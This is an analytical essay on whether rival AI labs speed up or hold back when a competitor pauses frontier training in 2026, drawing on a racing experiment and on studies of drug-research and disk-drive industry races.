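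The labs also faced the same political pressure. By August, members of Congress were working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release. Siegler compares the situation to a motor race under a caution flag, when all the drivers slow down and may not overtake. He notes that no formal agreement required the labs to slow down. He also mentions less flattering explanations, such as a shortage of compute or a wish to control spending before selling shares.

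A commercial explanation fits some of the events better than others. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares, and lower training costs could have pleased investors. But it has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not it uses it, so postponing a run by six weeks would save less than it seems. A compute shortage could explain a late run, but not why OpenAI also stopped evaluations and tool use in September.

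Competitors also could not safely take the 15.9% rise in Anthropic's share price on 30 November as proof that investors reward a pause. The index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes at the close that day, as Tech Trenches points out, so funds that follow those indexes had to buy it.

### Spending during the pauses

Unannounced acceleration could show up in rivals' spending, but the pauses were too short to leave a clear trace there. Suppose a lab withholds a fifth of its compute for ten days, or two days' worth of its total compute. A rival of the same size that replaced all of this would use about 2% more compute that quarter. A fleet that triples every year grows by about 32% in a quarter, so even an offset share of 1 could not be distinguished from that growth.

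The same calculation for a six-week delay gives about 9% of a quarter's compute. An observer with detailed figures might notice that much, but the period from November to January spans two quarters, and companies do not publish weekly figures for their training compute.

The spending plans that became public were already rising before the first training pause. In July, Amazon raised its 2026 capital spending plan to about $220 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*. Alphabet, Google's parent, raised its plan that month to between $195 billion and $205 billion, SiliconANGLE reported. SpaceX's leases to Anthropic and Google date from May and June, and chip rental prices had begun to recover by then.

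One increase in planned spending came after OpenAI's pause of September 2026. Anthropic told investors that month that it expected to spend $518 billion on infrastructure, and later put its planned compute spending at up to $567 billion, though the two totals may not cover the same items. Even if they do, Anthropic was delaying its own pretraining when it raised the figure, and it expects much of the capacity in 2027 or later. OpenAI's pause would be a poor reason to buy capacity that arrives so late.

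## Evidence from experiments and from races in other industries

The labs that slowed down in 2026 had suffered similar incidents and faced the same political pressure, so their conduct can't show how a lab responds to a rival's pause by itself. Researchers can hold those other factors fixed in an experiment. Economists have also studied how drug companies and disk drive makers responded to their competitors' research, over many years and many projects.

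### Players who see a competitor slow down

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online to act as companies in a two-player technological race. The analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs.

In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff. A player who chose it against a Safe opponent earned 2.4 units of the game's currency, and the opponent earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. The player who was furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

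Only the winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

Under these rules, a narrow lead was valuable, but widening it added more risk than it was worth. In a nine-round game (the expected length) with a maximum risk of 90% and an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins outright with a 10% risk of a setback, for expected earnings of 99 units. Choosing Unsafe every round lowers expected earnings to 12 units.

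Fernández Domingos and Han found no difference in how often players chose Unsafe when the maximum risk was 60% and when it was 90%, although they had predicted fewer Unsafe choices at 90%. From the second round on, about 56% of choices were Unsafe in both groups. The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which they added later. Players' willingness to gamble in a separate task did not predict their choices either.

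The researchers then looked for other explanations and found that the opponent's last move best predicted a player's next one. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The table applies their fullest regression to a pause, assuming that a player level with the opponent has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe when both have just chosen Safe.

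| Situation | Chance of choosing Unsafe next |
|---|---|
| Level, and both just chose Safe | 50% (assumed) |
| Level, and both just chose Unsafe | 69% |
| One step ahead after choosing Unsafe against a Safe opponent | 49% |
| One step behind after choosing Safe against an Unsafe opponent | 66% |

A lab that kept racing while its rival paused would be in the position of the player one step ahead. That player is 20 percentage points less likely to choose Unsafe again than if both had raced, which suggests that one side's restraint encourages the other's. The pausing lab would be in the position of the player one step behind, and would be more likely to take risks once it resumed.

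Despite the paper's title, very little of either change comes from being ahead or behind. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead cut a player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. That effect was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant in a similar regression. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, a bigger lead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices. A rival that gains its lead by racing while a competitor pauses is more like these players, so the experiment gives little reason to expect that the lead itself would make it race less.

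The effect of the opponent's move is stronger but may be overestimated. A player who likes risk might provoke the opponent into choosing Unsafe, then choose Unsafe again for the same reason. The regression would count that second choice as a response to the opponent. In another analysis, which accounts for some pairs being more inclined to play Unsafe throughout, the ratio falls from 1.8 to about 1.3 and narrowly misses statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their results as causal.

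The game also lacks the features that make AI development unusual. A setback hurts only the winner, so a player is no safer when the opponent slows down. Early steps don't make later steps faster, and players learn nothing useful from each other's technology. Nobody can stop completely or buy more speed, so the experiment can't be used to estimate an offset share. It is better evidence of how people respond to a competitor's visible choices, though the stakes were very small.

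### Drug companies' research budgets

Economists often use drug companies as an example of a patent race, in which each firm must spend more if its competitors do. *Racing To Invest?* (Cockburn and Henderson, 1994) tested this with more than 17 years of confidential records from ten large firms. The records showed each firm's spending on narrow research programmes, such as the search for one type of blood pressure drug.

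Two firms may raise their spending together because a scientific discovery has given both the same opportunity. To allow for this, Cockburn and Henderson looked for events that might have set off a race. In one approach, they took the 100 most cited papers in the life sciences each year and treated their publication as the start of a race. Cockburn describes this approach in a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), a book from OHE, a British health economics institute.

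Cockburn and Henderson found that the best predictor of a firm's spending on a drug programme was its spending the year before. Its sales of similar drugs had a small effect. Spending levels were only very weakly related across firms, and the relationship did not hold up once they allowed for scientific opportunity. When one firm's spending changed unexpectedly, its competitors' spending did not change to match.

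If AI labs behaved like this, a pause would not change rivals' research budgets, and the offset share would be close to 0. But drug companies seldom start or close a research programme, and they usually keep each programme's funding steady for three to five years. An AI lab can move chips from serving customers to research much more quickly. Most of a shift that lasted six weeks would also not show up in annual budgets.

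The missing correlation does not prove that the firms ignored each other. Cockburn notes that a follower may give up once the leader is well ahead, as in some of the patent-race models. Firms that had already settled into these roles would show little correlation in their spending, even though each had thought carefully about the others. The sample is also small, although the ten firms accounted for about a quarter of the world's drug research. It covers only drug discovery, not testing in patients.

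Cockburn and Henderson also compared how many important patents each firm obtained per dollar of research. A firm whose competitors were 10% more productive than average was about 2% more productive itself, which they attribute to knowledge spreading between companies. In a strict race, the opposite should happen, because a competitor's success leaves fewer discoveries for everyone else.

AI developers also learn from each other, so a pause could slow rivals by depriving them of results. The drug figures can't show how large this effect would be, because they measure success per dollar and a pause mainly reduces the amount of research. Drug companies also have to publish their patents, whereas an AI lab can keep a better training method secret.

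Two other differences might make AI labs respond more strongly than drug companies do. Drug research offers many separate prizes, so a firm that loses one can still win another. If AI development has one very large prize, a lab has more reason to watch its competitors. An AI lab might also become safer when a competitor cuts back, whereas a drug firm does not, because one company's drug research does not endanger the others.

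### When a competitor's trial ends

When a company abandons a drug during clinical trials, its competitors have a reason to continue, because they will face less competition if their own drugs succeed, and a reason to stop, because their drugs may have the same fault. An AI lab that pauses over a danger in its own model gives its rivals the same two reasons, which makes abandoned drug trials the closest parallel to a stopped training run.

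Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, describes the choice as a gamble. A firm goes on with a project if

p × V − c > the value of stopping

where p is the chance of success, V is what success would be worth and c is the cost of carrying on. A competitor's failure raises V, but it may lower p.

Suppose a firm would have to spend another $250 million on a drug that has a 30% chance of earning $1 billion. Its expected gain is $50 million, so if stopping is worth nothing, it continues. Now a competitor abandons a drug for the same disease, which raises the value of success to $1.4 billion. If the competitor's drug worked in an unrelated way, the firm's chance of success is still 30%, and its expected gain rises to $170 million. If the competitor's drug worked in the same way, the firm may cut its estimate of success to 15%. It would then expect to lose $40 million by continuing, even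 though it has one fewer competitor.

To see which effect is stronger in practice, Krieger assembled data on drug projects in clinical trials from 1997 to 2014. He focused on phase II trials, usually the first major test of whether a drug works. News of competitors' failures came at different times for different projects, so he could compare how often firms dropped a project after such news with how often they dropped similar projects without it.

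| What the competitor had abandoned | Change in the rate at which firms dropped their own project |
|---|---|
| Same disease, same technology | More than doubled |
| Different disease, same technology | Up 18% |
| Same disease, different technology | No change on average |

Firms therefore responded much more to the warning than to the loss of a competitor. Krieger estimates that without this learning, firms would have run phase II trials for another 1,683 project-quarters (3.7% more), and that the learning redirected over $2 billion of research spending.

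Some of these projects might have failed anyway, since drugs that work the same way can share a flaw that each company discovers for itself. Krieger repeated his analysis on projects less likely to have failed independently, and concluded that independent failures did not explain the results.

Even the strongest warning left most projects running. If firms normally drop five out of 100 projects over some period, doubling that rate means they drop ten and continue 90. Krieger does not report a simple baseline like this, but most projects would still continue as long as firms drop them fairly rarely. Similarly, a lab that pauses because of a serious fault could make its rivals much more likely to stop, and most of them could still continue.

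This evidence suggests that rivals' responses depend more on the reason for a pause than on the gap it leaves in the market. If a lab found a danger that similar models probably share, and published enough for others to check it, its rivals would be in the position of a drug company whose closest competitor's drug had just failed. No incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November, so that delay was more like the failure of an unrelated drug.

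Krieger found one exception that could apply to frontier AI. When a drug had few competitors and one that used a different technology failed, firms became less likely to drop their own project. Only a handful of companies compete at the frontier, so a pause might strengthen a rival's commitment to its plans if it gives no warning of problems with them. The finding doesn't show that the rival would speed up, because Krieger measured whether firms abandoned projects, not whether they spent more on the ones they kept.

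He also found that firms responded less to all kinds of news once a drug had reached the final stage of trials. Similarly, a lab that has nearly finished a frontier run has less to save by stopping, and may have tested its partly trained model enough to trust its own results over a competitor's. A pause might therefore influence rivals more if it comes early in their own runs.

Competitors in drug development learn from each other's trial results, as AI developers do from each other's work, and this is the similarity that matters most here. But a drug company that ignores a warning risks wasting its own money, which gives it a strong reason to pay attention. Much of the harm from a dangerous AI model could fall on other people, so a lab might believe the warning and carry on. Drug projects are also easier to give up, because a firm that drops one can continue with its others. A lab that stops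 training its main model delays much of the work it would have built on that model. Finally, drug companies usually don't resume an abandoned trial, while rivals expect a paused lab to return.

### Catching up from behind

A lab that pauses may be behind when it returns. For many years, makers of hard disk drives competed to fit more data onto each disk, and the lead changed repeatedly. Lerner (1997), in *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, found that firms trailing the leader innovated more than the leader did. The pattern remained after he controlled for technological opportunity, shortages of finance and firms entering or leaving the industry.

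One explanation, from the economist Jennifer Reinganum, is that a leader's new product takes many of its sales from the leader's old one. The economist Mitsuru Igami estimated how much this mattered for disk drive makers between 1981 and 1998. Established firms could innovate more cheaply than new ones and had strong reasons to innovate first, yet they moved later. Reluctance to compete with their own products explained at least 51% of the delay.

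A competitor's pause could be less tempting to exploit if it raises a lab's earnings from its existing model. Suppose a lab earns $10 billion a year and expects its next model to raise that to $15 billion, a gain of $5 billion. If the pause brings it customers worth $2 billion a year before the new model is ready, and the new model would still bring the total to $15 billion, the gain from releasing it falls to $3 billion. But the lab can count on keeping those customers only if the competitor stays away for a long time. AI developers also seem less reluctant than disk drive makers to replace their own products. Anthropic, for example, announced new Claude models in September and November 2026.

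What happens to the lab that paused will probably depend mainly on how far it falls behind. *Knowledge Diffusion through Employee Mobility* (Franco and Filson, 2000) summarises another of Lerner's results from the 1970s and 1980s: firms close behind the leaders tended to catch up, while those further behind were more likely to leave the industry. A six-week delay would probably leave a leading lab close enough to want to catch up. This is consistent with the theoretical model in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation* (Doraszelski, 2003), where research builds on earlier research and the firm that is behind tries harder under some conditions.

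If so, some of the time gained by a short pause may be lost when the pausing lab hurries afterwards. The offset share covers only rivals, so it would not include this loss.

Lerner found weaker effects where firms made disk drives for their own computers or where many new firms were entering. If AI developers follow the same pattern, Google, which puts Gemini into its own products, might respond less to its place in the race than a lab that depends on selling its models.

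Disk drives resemble AI in that each generation built on the know-how behind the last, and that know-how spread between companies, much of it through people. According to Franco and Filson, Clayton Christensen counted about 40 firms in 20 years whose founders had left existing disk drive makers, roughly a quarter of all new entrants. One company, Shugart, had seven such descendants, including the four largest suppliers to American computer makers in 1991.

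Franco and Filson found that these new competitors came from the firms with the most advanced technology, not simply from the largest firms. A long pause at a leading AI lab could therefore lead some staff to start their own companies, as well as sending others to existing rivals. The new companies would first have to find training compute, so they could hardly fill the gap left by a six-week pause, but they might fill one left by a pause of a year or two.

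Evidence from the disk drive industry doesn't show how fear of a shared disaster would change firms' responses to a rival's delay. A manufacturer that rushed out an unreliable drive risked its customers' data and its own reputation, but its competitors could only gain from the mistake.
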